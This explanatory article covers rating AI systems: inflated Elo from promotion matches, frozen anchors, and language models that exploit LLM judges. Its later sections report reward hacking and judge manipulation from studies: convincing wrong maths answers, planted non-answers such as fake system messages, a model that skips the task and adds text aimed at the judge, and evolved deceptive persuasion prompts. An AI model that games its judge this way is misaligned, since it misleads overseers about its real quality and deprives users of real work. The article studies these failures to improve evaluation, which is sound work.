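The selection rule could still work even if the ratings were biased. ez4u, another poster there, dismissed the published graph as "cute PR" but said the 55% threshold had worked as a way to produce stronger and stronger networks. Each candidate was the previous network with some extra training, so it was probably a little stronger even when its match result was mostly luck. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, dropped promotion matches.

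### The same network, 882 points higher

Leela Zero's volunteers also ran matches against ELF v0, a stronger Go network from Facebook's researchers that never changed. To estimate ELF's rating, they took Leela Zero's published rating at the time and added the gap implied by ELF's win rate. A reply to chut collected the results:

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero's published rating | ELF's win rate | ELF's implied rating |
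|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
| 5 May | 10,959 | 94% | 11,444 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

Between 4 May and 30 July, ELF's implied rating rose by 882 points. By the Elo formula, the July ELF should beat the May ELF in 99.4% of games, although they are the same network. Leela Zero's published rating rose by 1,114 points over the same period, so its real gain, measured against ELF, was 232 points, about a fifth of the published figure. By 25 August the published gain had grown to 1,506 points and the real gain to 322, still about a fifth.

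The 232-point figure is a rough estimate. If each match had 400 games, sampling error alone would give it a standard error of about 40 points. ELF may also have been good at exploiting weaknesses that all of Leela Zero's networks shared, in which case Leela Zero had improved more against other opponents than against ELF. But Leela Zero's training data included some of ELF's games, which may have helped it against ELF in particular.

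The comparison doesn't show how much of the inflation came from luck and how much from gains that didn't carry over to other opponents. Replaying the promotion matches could separate the two. If luck were the cause, the newer networks would win by less the second time. If the gains were real but specific to the predecessor, each network would repeat its 55% result against its predecessor, and only matches between more distant networks would fall short of the prediction.

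### The bias in other training runs

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a version of Leela Zero to maximise the final score margin on a 9×9 board. They kept the 400-game promotion test and its 55% threshold, and they state that ratings based only on these matches are biased upward. Their last network reached 4,720 on that scale.

To get a better estimate, they matched every fourth promoted network, 14 in all, against 32 networks from their earlier Go program, SAI, rated from 683 to 3,501. They played 207 matches of 20 games each and fitted the ratings to all the results together, including older matches among the SAI networks. Even their first rough calibration put the last network at 2,950, about 1,770 points lower than the promotion matches had. Some of that difference could come from where each scale starts, so the change in rating during training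 is a cleaner test.

From the 52nd promotion to the 56th, the uncalibrated rating rose by 146 points, or 36.5 per promotion. That is barely above the minimum for passing, as we would expect if the candidates were passing by luck. The calibrated ratings confirm this, since they show no relevant improvement after the network was last enlarged, before the 52nd promotion. Pasqualini and colleagues had decided to stop after 40 failed candidates in a row, but even if every candidate is only as strong as the champion, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of 40 will pass by luck.

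Training ratings can also put methods in the wrong order. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020) trained programs to play small versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang under four training objectives, with eight runs of each. In 6×6 Othello, the ratings calculated during training rose fastest for the two objectives that combined predicting moves with predicting the winner. But when all 32 final programs and a random player competed in a round robin, the programs trained only to predict the winner ranked highest. Programs from different runs had not played each other during training, so their training ratings were not on a common scale. Wang and colleagues recommend using a tournament of final models instead.

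### Fitting a rating to frozen anchors

A full tournament between all saved versions takes a lot of compute, and adding new players to it can change everyone's rating. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems in its benchmark for StarCraft II agents that learn only from recorded games. It rates each new agent against seven fixed opponents: one of the game's built-in bots and six reference agents.

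1. The developers calculate the references' ratings once and freeze them, with the bot set at 1000.
2. The new agent plays all seven on every map in the benchmark, with each side's race drawn at random.
3. A fit finds the new agent's rating that makes its results most likely, without changing any other rating.
4. If the agent wins every game, no finite rating fits, and the developers have to add stronger references.

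If the agent plays each reference equally often, step 3 amounts to finding the rating R for which

sum of actual scores against the references = sum of expected scores at rating R

(The formulas printed in the paper need two corrections. The formula for the win probability has its sign reversed, and the quantity to maximise counts only wins, which would send the rating to infinity. A working fit has to count losses too.)

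Measuring each version directly against frozen anchors stops errors from building up along a chain of versions. Even without selection, each link in a chain measured over 400 games has a standard error of about 17 points, so a rating after 50 links has a standard error of about 123. A direct measurement over 400 games against an evenly matched anchor has a standard error of about 17, however many versions came in between. Newcomers also can't inflate the scale by losing points to the anchors, because the anchors' ratings don't move.

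If an anchor's frozen rating is 50 points too high, every agent rated only against that anchor will also be rated 50 points too high. This error cancels only when developers compare agents rated against the same anchors.

The anchor's settings also have to stay the same, because a Go network plays better with more search. If an anchor gets a faster computer and searches more, it becomes a stronger opponent even though its network hasn't changed. Pasqualini and colleagues therefore gave both sides 400 search steps per move. They also alternated the colours.

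### One anchor is not enough

During training, Mathieu and colleagues test agents only against the built-in bot, because it is much cheaper, and use the results to tune settings and drop unpromising experiments. Converting those win rates into ratings gives a different picture from the full set of opponents:

| Agent | Win rate against the bot | Rating implied by the bot alone | Rating from all the references |
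|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 95% | about 1,510 | 1,578 |
| Emphatic Offline Actor-Critic | 97% | about 1,600 | 1,563 |
| Offline Actor-Critic | 98% | about 1,680 | 1,548 |
| Fine-tuned Behavior Cloning | 95% | about 1,510 | 1,485 |

Results against the bot rank the top three agents in reverse order. They also don't separate the first agent from the last, although the two are 93 points apart on the full scale. Part of this may be luck, because the bot is so much weaker than the agents that a few games change an agent's implied rating a lot.

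An agent that wins 95 of 100 games against an anchor is about 511 points above it, with a standard error of about 80 points. Against an evenly matched anchor, 100 games would give a standard error of 35 points. Reaching that precision at a 95% win rate takes about 530 games. The uncertainty is also lopsided, since two more wins would raise the estimate by 92 points and two fewer would lower it by 62.

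AlphaStar's final version is rated 2,968 on this scale, while the strongest reference is rated 1,578. A gap that large predicts about one loss in 3,000 games, so a handful of results determine the rating. AlphaStar is clearly far stronger than the references, but the last few hundred points of its rating mean little. Pasqualini and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their best network lost every game against an SAI network rated 3,500, so they had to switch to a weaker panel.

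More games reduce sampling error, but they don't help when the rating model itself fails over long distances. The results of that weaker panel, at 200 games per opponent, show this:

| Approximate rating of the SAI anchor | Score of the best network | Implied rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.5% | 2,727 | 101 |
| 2,500 | 92.5% | 2,936 | 47 |
| 3,000 | 48.0% | 2,986 | 25 |
| 3,500 | 15.5% | 3,205 | 34 |

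All four rows describe the same network, but the estimates differ by up to 478 points. Stronger anchors give higher estimates, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. The strongest and weakest anchors are 1,500 points apart by their own ratings, but only about 1,020 apart by their results against this network. The anchors' ratings were approximate, but gaps measured among SAI's networks may also shrink when the opponent plays in a different style, as Leela Zero's gains did against ELF.

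A joint fit to all four results gives a rating of about 3,024. This estimate depends mostly on the result against the anchor rated 3,000, because close matches are the most informative. Pasqualini and colleagues therefore scheduled only matches between networks of roughly similar strength for the final ratings.

### When training targets the anchors

Anchors measure general strength only if the agents haven't adapted specifically to them. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) shows how specific such adaptation can be. Its programs, evolved by the language-model method mentioned earlier, play Core War, in which each program tries to make the others crash.

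The first experiment ran a separate 1,000-step evolutionary search against each of 294 human-written programs. Of these human programs, 283 could be beaten or matched by at least one evolved program. But on average, a single evolved program could beat or match only 27.9% of the 294.

Each human program had been the training target of one search, so the figure of 283 measures how well evolution can solve a problem it has trained on. A single evolved program had trained against only one of the 294, which makes the 27.9% close to a test on unfamiliar opponents. A developer who used one frozen program as both the training target and the rating anchor would see the rating rise but learn little about performance against the other 293.

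In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that changing the opponents helped. They ran the method over several rounds, with the champions of earlier rounds as opponents. They started 96 separate runs from different human programs and tested the champions against 317 human programs that hadn't been used in training. The average share of these programs that a champion could beat or match rose over the rounds. One of the programs they picked out as examples beat 80.1% of the human programs and beat or matched 84.5%, but because it was hand-picked, its scores don't show how well the method typically does.

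Changing opponents can make programs more general even when the opponents are few, since the average also rose when each round used only the previous champion. Keeping older champions as opponents helps prevent cycles. Going from one past champion to ten cut the number of rock-paper-scissors trios by 77%.

Ding (2026), in *ShuttleArena*, found a related pattern in simulated badminton. Agents first trained mainly against their newest saved versions, and their ratings levelled off after about 3 million steps. Ding then continued training with a broader mix:

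- 70% of opponents came from older saved versions, with more weight on the later ones.
- 20% came from the newest versions.
- 10% were simple hand-written players.

With the broader mix, agents kept improving until 5 or 6 million steps. Results varied across the five independent training runs per method, but the average difference was clear.

Ding measured progress against a fixed pool of saved versions, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later agents usually beat earlier ones, but not always, and Ding warns that an agent can improve against the current pool while getting worse against an older style. The fixed pool is also a limited test because its members came from the same kind of training as the agents, so practice against older versions may have prepared the agents for it. An outside opponent with a different style would be a stronger check.

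### Choosing a set of anchors

A larger set limits how much a candidate can gain from one anchor's weakness. Suppose all the anchors are rated 1500, and a candidate with a true strength of 1500 has found a trick that beats one of them 95% of the time. It wins half its games against the rest:

| Number of anchors | Overall score | Rating above true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 511 points |
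| 3 | 65% | 107 |
| 10 | 54.5% | 31 |
| 30 | 51.5% | 10 |

This works only if the anchors have different weaknesses. Thirty saved versions from one training run may all lose to the same trick, and the candidate would then be overrated by 511 points again. So adding one opponent from another project, as Leela Zero's volunteers did with ELF, can be more useful than adding ten more versions of the same program.

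A large set also hides the candidate's weaknesses. If a candidate loses 95% of its games to one anchor out of 30, its rating drops by only 10 points. Mathieu and colleagues therefore also report robustness, which in their results matches the agent's lowest win rate against any reference. MuZero Supervised with search scores 50% on this measure, and plain behaviour cloning, which only imitates human players, scores 25%.

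Developers also have to decide whether to publish the anchors. Public anchors let anyone reproduce a rating or rate a new system without permission, but anyone can also train against them. Even developers who don't will tend to keep versions that happen to beat them. Hiding the anchors prevents direct training, as with AlphaStar's validation agents, which DeepMind kept out of the league. But hidden anchors still lose some of their value each time a developer uses their results to choose between versions, because this favours versions that beat them.

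A sensible compromise is to use public anchors for everyday testing and hidden ones for occasional checks. If a system gains 200 points against the public anchors but only 60 against the hidden ones, and the difference is larger than the sampling error, most of the improvement probably doesn't carry over. AlphaStar Unplugged partly follows this approach. It tunes agents against the bot and saves the other six references for fully trained agents.

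### Replacing anchors without losing the scale

Anchors become less useful as candidates grow too strong for them and as training or selection gradually adapts to them. To address the first problem, an organiser could add a stronger anchor once the best candidate beats the strongest existing one about three quarters of the time. A match with a 76% favourite gives nearly three quarters as much information as an even one, but a match with a 90% favourite gives only about a third. Waiting until a candidate wins every game, which is when the fit in AlphaStar Unplugged breaks down, would be rather late.

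That rule doesn't prevent adaptation, since an optimiser can adapt to an anchor that is still a close match. Replacing part of the hidden set on a fixed schedule limits how long candidates have to adapt to it. Keeping some of the old anchors lets evaluators still notice when a candidate has forgotten a skill.

The old and new sets also need matches that connect them. Ding connected the two training methods by having both groups of agents play the same fixed opponents and fitting all the results together. To add a replacement anchor, the organiser can hold the old ratings fixed, play the new anchor against several old ones, and then freeze its rating too. With 1,200 fairly even games, that rating has a standard error of about 10 points relative to the old anchors. If the new anchor played only one old anchor, a favourable match-up would shift every rating measured on the new set.

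If the organiser links each new set only to the previous one, the scale can drift again, though less severely. After ten replacements with an error of 10 points each, the scale has a standard error of about 32 points. The drift is worse if new anchors are past leaders that keep the ratings they won with, since those ratings are probably too high. New anchors should therefore play fresh matches before the organiser freezes their ratings. Occasional matches between the newest anchors and much older ones can reveal accumulated drift, although a very large gap in strength makes this check imprecise.

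Before retiring the old set, the organiser can also rate several ordinary candidates against both sets. If five candidates all rate 38 to 42 points higher on the new set, subtracting 40 points from the new ratings puts both sets on one scale. If the differences instead range from −60 to +140, each with a standard error of 20, no single correction will work, because the two sets reward different skills.

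## How can a candidate win over the judge without getting better?

In Go, StarCraft and chess, the rules determine who won. Matches between language models need a judge, and a judge can make the same mistake repeatedly. A candidate that benefits from the mistake gains rating points against every opponent, including frozen anchors.

Judges make more mistakes on some kinds of output than on others. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers but 90% of those containing a particular convincing error. If 2% of wrong answers contain that error, the judge accepts 11.6% of all wrong answers and looks reliable. Selecting the answers the judge accepts makes the error more common. Once 80% of wrong answers contain it, the judge accepts 74% of all wrong answers. The judge hasn't changed, but its accuracy on ordinary outputs no longer predicts its accuracy on the selected ones.

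### What is a favoured trait worth?

Suppose a judge prefers answers with some irrelevant trait in 60% of otherwise even matches. As with the length preference in the Chatbot Arena example, the trait is then worth about 70 points. If it changes the judge's odds by the same factor in every match, it is worth 70 points against any opponent without it:

| Opponent's true strength | Win rate without the trait | Win rate with the trait |
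|---|---|---|
| 200 points weaker | 76% | 83% |
| Equal | 50% | 60% |
| 200 points stronger | 24% | 32% |

These results fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so you can't tell the trait from real strength by looking at the ratings. More opponents would dilute a trick that works against only one of them, and fresh matches would remove a lucky lead, but neither would reduce the 70 points the trait adds. Traits can also add up, so three independent ones worth 70 points each would give a candidate a 77% win rate against an equally good opponent.

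If candidates pass the trait on to their offspring, it spreads. For example, suppose 1% of a large pool of equally strong candidates have the trait. In each generation, every candidate plays one random opponent, and the program deletes the loser and copies the winner. The trait's share rises to 6% after ten generations, 29% after 20 and 75% after 30. The trait gives less of an advantage within the pool as more opponents have it, but against frozen anchors without it, the whole pool appears to have improved by up to 70 points.

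### Which traits do judges favour?

Many judges favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for the least biased judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 19.2 for the most biased, Qwen 3 8B. A difference of 19.2 points gives the answer in the favoured position an advantage of about 140 Elo points.

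The direction of position bias can also change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, order affected the same model's verdict in 329 comparisons. It favoured the second answer in 273 and the first in 27. Candidates don't normally choose their position, so this bias mostly adds noise if the program randomises the order. It helps particular candidates only when the program tends to put them in the same position.

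Candidates control the length of their answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by padding 50 answers with elaboration that added no facts. Three judges preferred the padded versions, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. The same judges chose a complete answer over a shortened one 88% to 100% of the time, so they rewarded filler even though they could detect missing content.

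Judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which are trained to score outputs, on pairs of right and wrong maths solutions. One picked the right solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the right solution was concise. An optimiser might therefore produce longer or shorter text depending on the judge.

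A confident tone can help too. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated job interviews that had the same technical content but differed in tone. In a small sample, it rated the applicant as having at least basic competence in 7 of 11 confident interviews and 2 of 11 hedged ones. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that more assertive wording moved ordinary judges' outcome probabilities by about 4 to 11 percentage points, equivalent to about 28 to 78 Elo points in an otherwise even match.

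The evidence on whether judges favour their own outputs is more mixed. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when it couldn't see who wrote it. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges rated their own selections slightly lower when they couldn't see whose they were. These judges rated selections instead of generated text, which removed differences in style. Both findings could hold if judges mainly respond to a familiar writing style. When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection as the judge's own, its score rose whether or not the label was true.

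Familiarity may not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was still 1.48 for code but only 1.03 for health questions.

Some apparent self-preference also just reflects a judge's inability to solve the problem. Such a judge will often accept its own wrong answer, but it might accept another model's too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours those of an equally capable model.

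A judge's self-preference matters most when different models compete and one of them is related to the judge. If a single model writes every candidate's answers, as in many prompt optimisers, the candidates may all benefit about equally.

### Convincing wrong answers to maths problems

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, followed a model as it learned to satisfy its judge on a task with checkable answers. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, answered school maths problems from GSM8K and judged its own answers. Each of two rounds had three steps:

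1. The model answered 128 questions four times each.
2. Acting as the judge, without an answer key, it accepted or rejected each attempt.
3. Training made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 other questions, using an answer key not used in training. Over three runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

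The explanation is the judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts:

pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

In the run that Zhou breaks down, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65.1% to 90.6%. About four in five answers were wrong, so this increase accounts for nearly all of the rise in the pass rate.

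Since the model was also the judge, training might have made it more lenient. To test this, Zhou froze the original judge and gave it the model's wrong answers to a subset of 128 questions, from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before, so a preference for length doesn't explain the increase. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the later wrong answers than the earlier ones.

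In control runs that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation.

The 20% accuracy is artificially low because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first. In a single run that allowed reasoning, on a variant of the task, the model started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 8.6 percentage points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a judge can't overstate a model's accuracy by much if the model is nearly always right.

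Llama-3.1-8B, in the same double role, showed a similar but weaker effect. Zhou attributes the weaker effect to a stricter judge. At the start, it accepted only 13% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B, so training had fewer accepted wrong answers to reinforce.

Zhou turns this into a risk score, the initial false-positive rate times the share of wrong answers, and reports that it ranks settings by how badly they inflate. However, it misranks the four sizes of Qwen3. The 8B model has the lowest score, at 0.30, and its judge was the strictest of the four at first, but its gap after training is the second largest, at 62 percentage points. A judge's initial strictness is a useful warning sign, but it can't show how many convincing errors will emerge during training.

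Chance also affects whether a candidate wins over the judge. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 with no real change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly.

Selection can produce the same effect without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them. With one program per problem, the judge passed about 47% and 27% worked. When the judge chose from all 16, it passed about 88% of its choices, but only 29% worked. This resembles the winner's curse, but having the same judge score the chosen program again wouldn't necessarily correct it, because the judge may repeat its mistake.

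### Which loophole will a model find first?

A judge can have many weaknesses, but training can reward only those that the model's outputs happen to hit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which weakness a model will exploit first. For each kind of output that might fool the judge, they calculate its exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start:

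exposure = responses per step × share of responses of that kind × share of those that the judge accepts

Some judges mark non-answers as correct, such as a bare claim that the answer is right. Researchers have studied 14 known kinds, which judges accepted even though they could see the reference answer. Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with 256 responses per step and a judge's verdict as the only reward.

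Without intervention, the model produced such non-answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for it to learn from. Lyu and colleagues therefore added them to the data for an earlier round of fine-tuning, each at a rate between 0.3% and 4%.

Two runs with the same judge show why both factors matter:

| Run | Kind of non-answer | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first? |
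|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| A | Empty explanations | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B | Empty explanations | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| B | Fake system messages | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

In run A, the judge was more likely to accept the empty explanations, but the model produced them too rarely. In run B, the model produced more fake system messages, but the judge rejected most of them.

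Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind of non-answer exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the kind that the model produced most often in only two. Ten further runs tested predictions under new conditions. In four of them, a rule blocked one kind of non-answer, and exposure correctly predicted which kind would be exploited first in three. In the other six, only two kinds were planted. Exposure correctly predicted which would be exploited first in all six, and also the range of training steps in which exploitation would begin.

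The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the trained model would exploit them. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the trained model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run.

No exploitation occurred on easy problems. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same problem. On a hard problem most of the others fail, so an accepted non-answer stands out and has about 2.6 times as much influence on training as it would on an easy problem. A tournament should show a similar pattern, since a non-answer that the judge accepts gains most when its opponents also fail.

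Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs the model later adopted a second kind of non-answer, each time one that the judge accepted more readily. The evidence also comes from a single small model and from known, planted tricks. Three control runs without planting showed no exploitation, so the results are weak evidence about how often it would arise naturally, or about tricks that nobody has listed.

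### Can learning to persuade make a system better?

Winning over a judge doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* compared two ways of evolving prompts for debates about reading-comprehension questions. Two debaters who had read the text argued for different answers, and a judge who hadn't read it picked one. Prompts earned higher persuasion ratings by winning debates, whether or not they were defending the right answer. Pairs of prompts earned higher truth ratings by helping the judge choose correctly.

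Both versions ran for 20 generations. The measure of success was the generalisation gap, the accuracy on training questions minus the accuracy on new ones, for the 15 top-rated entries. These are the gaps in percentage points for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Training questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
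| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Persuasion had the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 conditions. The paper's headline figure, an advantage of 13.94 points, comes from the smallest model with only three training questions. With 100 training questions, the two methods differed by at most about three points at every model size.

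A low gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Truth optimisation picks prompts by their accuracy on the training questions, so the winner's curse widens its gap, especially with only three questions. Persuasion optimisation doesn't select for that accuracy, so its gap should be near zero even if the prompts haven't improved.

Accuracy on new questions is more informative. On this measure, persuasion often matched or beat truth optimisation, even though it never used the right answers. In one setting, prompts' ratings correlated with their accuracy on new questions at 0.89, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for DEEVO. However, that calculation included a group of prompts that the program deliberately kept bad. Their low ratings and low accuracy probably strengthen the correlation, which could be much weaker among the best prompts.

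The debate format may explain part of the success. In the accuracy test, both debaters use the same prompt, so both can use the same rhetorical tricks. If the tricks cancel out, the side with better evidence from the text should have an advantage. A candidate that submits a single answer has no opponent to offset its tricks. The experiment also limited each argument to 150 words, which left little room to exploit a preference for length.

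Even so, selection didn't reliably favour honest argument. In one run, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the search, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two generations. In a published example, deceptive prompts had evolved into instructions to claim unmatched expertise and broad expert agreement. The paper warns against optimising for persuasion alone. It tested one model family on one dataset and changed only the prompts, so it doesn't show what would happen if training changed the model itself.

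### When there is no answer key

An answer key makes exploitation easy to detect. Checking 200 answers against it measures accuracy with a standard error of about three percentage points, which is more than enough precision to reveal a gap like Zhou's. Essays, stories and advice have no answer key, so evaluators usually use another judge, which may have the same weaknesses.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this kind of task at Meta. The researchers used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three small language models to get high scores from each judge, and used gpt-oss-120b to score their responses to 1,000 new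 prompts.

Nearly all the models eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. With judges that didn't reason, the scores from the strong model rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges that had learned from the strong model's reasoning, the scores from the strong model kept rising.

How well a judge agreed with the strong model on ordinary outputs didn't predict which of these would happen:

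| Judge used in training | Agreement with the strong model (100 is perfect) | Strong model's final scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without the strong model's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, taught with the strong model's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught with the strong model's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

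Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind the high scores in the last two rows and found that the scores were misleading. One of these models, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, used the same strategy in all of more than 100 examples. It avoided the task and added text that led the judge to approve of the result. Changing the strong model's instructions to target this behaviour didn't stop it from being fooled.

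The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compared answers in pairs. The small model scored 89.6% in creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. By the Elo formula, 89.6% puts it about 374 points above the baseline opponent. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. But another version, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also with the help of text aimed at the judge.

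A plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the strong model's weaknesses along with its standards, so the same outputs fooled both. Training rewarded only the score, so the trained models could have arrived at these outputs by trial and error, even though the text looks like deliberate manipulation. Two of the three models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so this kind of training doesn't always produce the strategy.

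Liu and colleagues could recognise the exploit because the outputs plainly failed to do what the user had asked. A subtler change would be much harder to classify. If a model learns to write longer, more confident essays and its win rate rises to 60%, the essays may be more thorough, or the judge may just favour the style. Its rating rises by 70 points either way, and even careful readers could disagree about which explanation is right.

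## Do held-out, rotating and combined judges stop candidates from exploiting the judge?

A developer who can't remove a judge's weakness can use several judges together, switch between them, or keep one out of training as a check. Combining judges reduces the effect of a weakness that only some of them have, and rotating them has a similar effect. A held-out judge can reveal exploitation but doesn't prevent it. All three methods work poorly when the judges share a weakness.

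### What does averaging remove?

Researchers first tested this kind of defence on reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that optimising against a group of reward models often led to less exploitation than optimising against one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that a group reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because some bad outputs fooled every member. Groups worked better when their members already differed before they were fine-tuned into reward models.

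A simple formula explains both results. Suppose M judges make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation r. Averaging their scores leaves

remaining share of the error variance = r + (1 − r) / M

The shared part, r, stays the same however many judges the developer adds. The table gives the typical error (standard deviation) of the average as a percentage of a single judge's:

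| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 45% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 60% | 53% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 77% | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 86% | 82% | 80% | 77% |

Five judges cost five times as much as one, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they reduce the typical error by only 18%, about as much as 1.5 independent judges would.

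Trying more candidates can cancel that improvement. As with ratings inflated by luck, a single judge overrates the top-scoring of 16 equally good candidates by 1.77 typical errors on average. The five-judge average overrates it by 1.46, but if the optimiser tries about 40 candidates instead of 16, the overstatement returns to 1.77. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that, for a wider class of errors, the overstatement grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

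They also prove that nobody can find the shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five judges were fooled into adding three points. The scores are the same in both cases. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors that differ from judge to judge, which averaging already reduces.

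### How often do judges make the same mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven model families on language puzzles, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

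Adding more judges helps little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same kind of puzzles with 32 judges and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes.

Newer and stronger models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers from a benchmark with known preferences:

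| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Using judges from different providers doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. The models in the third row come from three companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each is wrong on 8% of examples, two of them are both wrong on about 5%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

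Frontier and open judges had an error correlation of only 0.07, so mixing them gives more independent evidence, but not always better verdicts. A majority vote of the mixed group was right on 91.5% of these examples, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

Some of this shared error may come from bad reference labels, since judges that correctly reject a bad label are all marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation. Human annotators weren't independent either, although they did better than the models, at 4.0 to 5.8 on Kohli's measure.

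Ignoring these correlations also makes the error bars on a rating too small. If ten judges each vote on 100 matches, fitting the votes as 1,000 separate matches gives standard errors about 1.7 times too small, assuming the correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found on their full set of examples. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one side was significantly better when the test counted every vote separately, but not when it counted each example once.

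### Average, majority vote or lowest score?

Suppose an honest answer deserves 6 out of 10 and all five judges give it a 6. A rival answer deserves a 5 but contains a trick, and any judge that falls for the trick gives it a 10:

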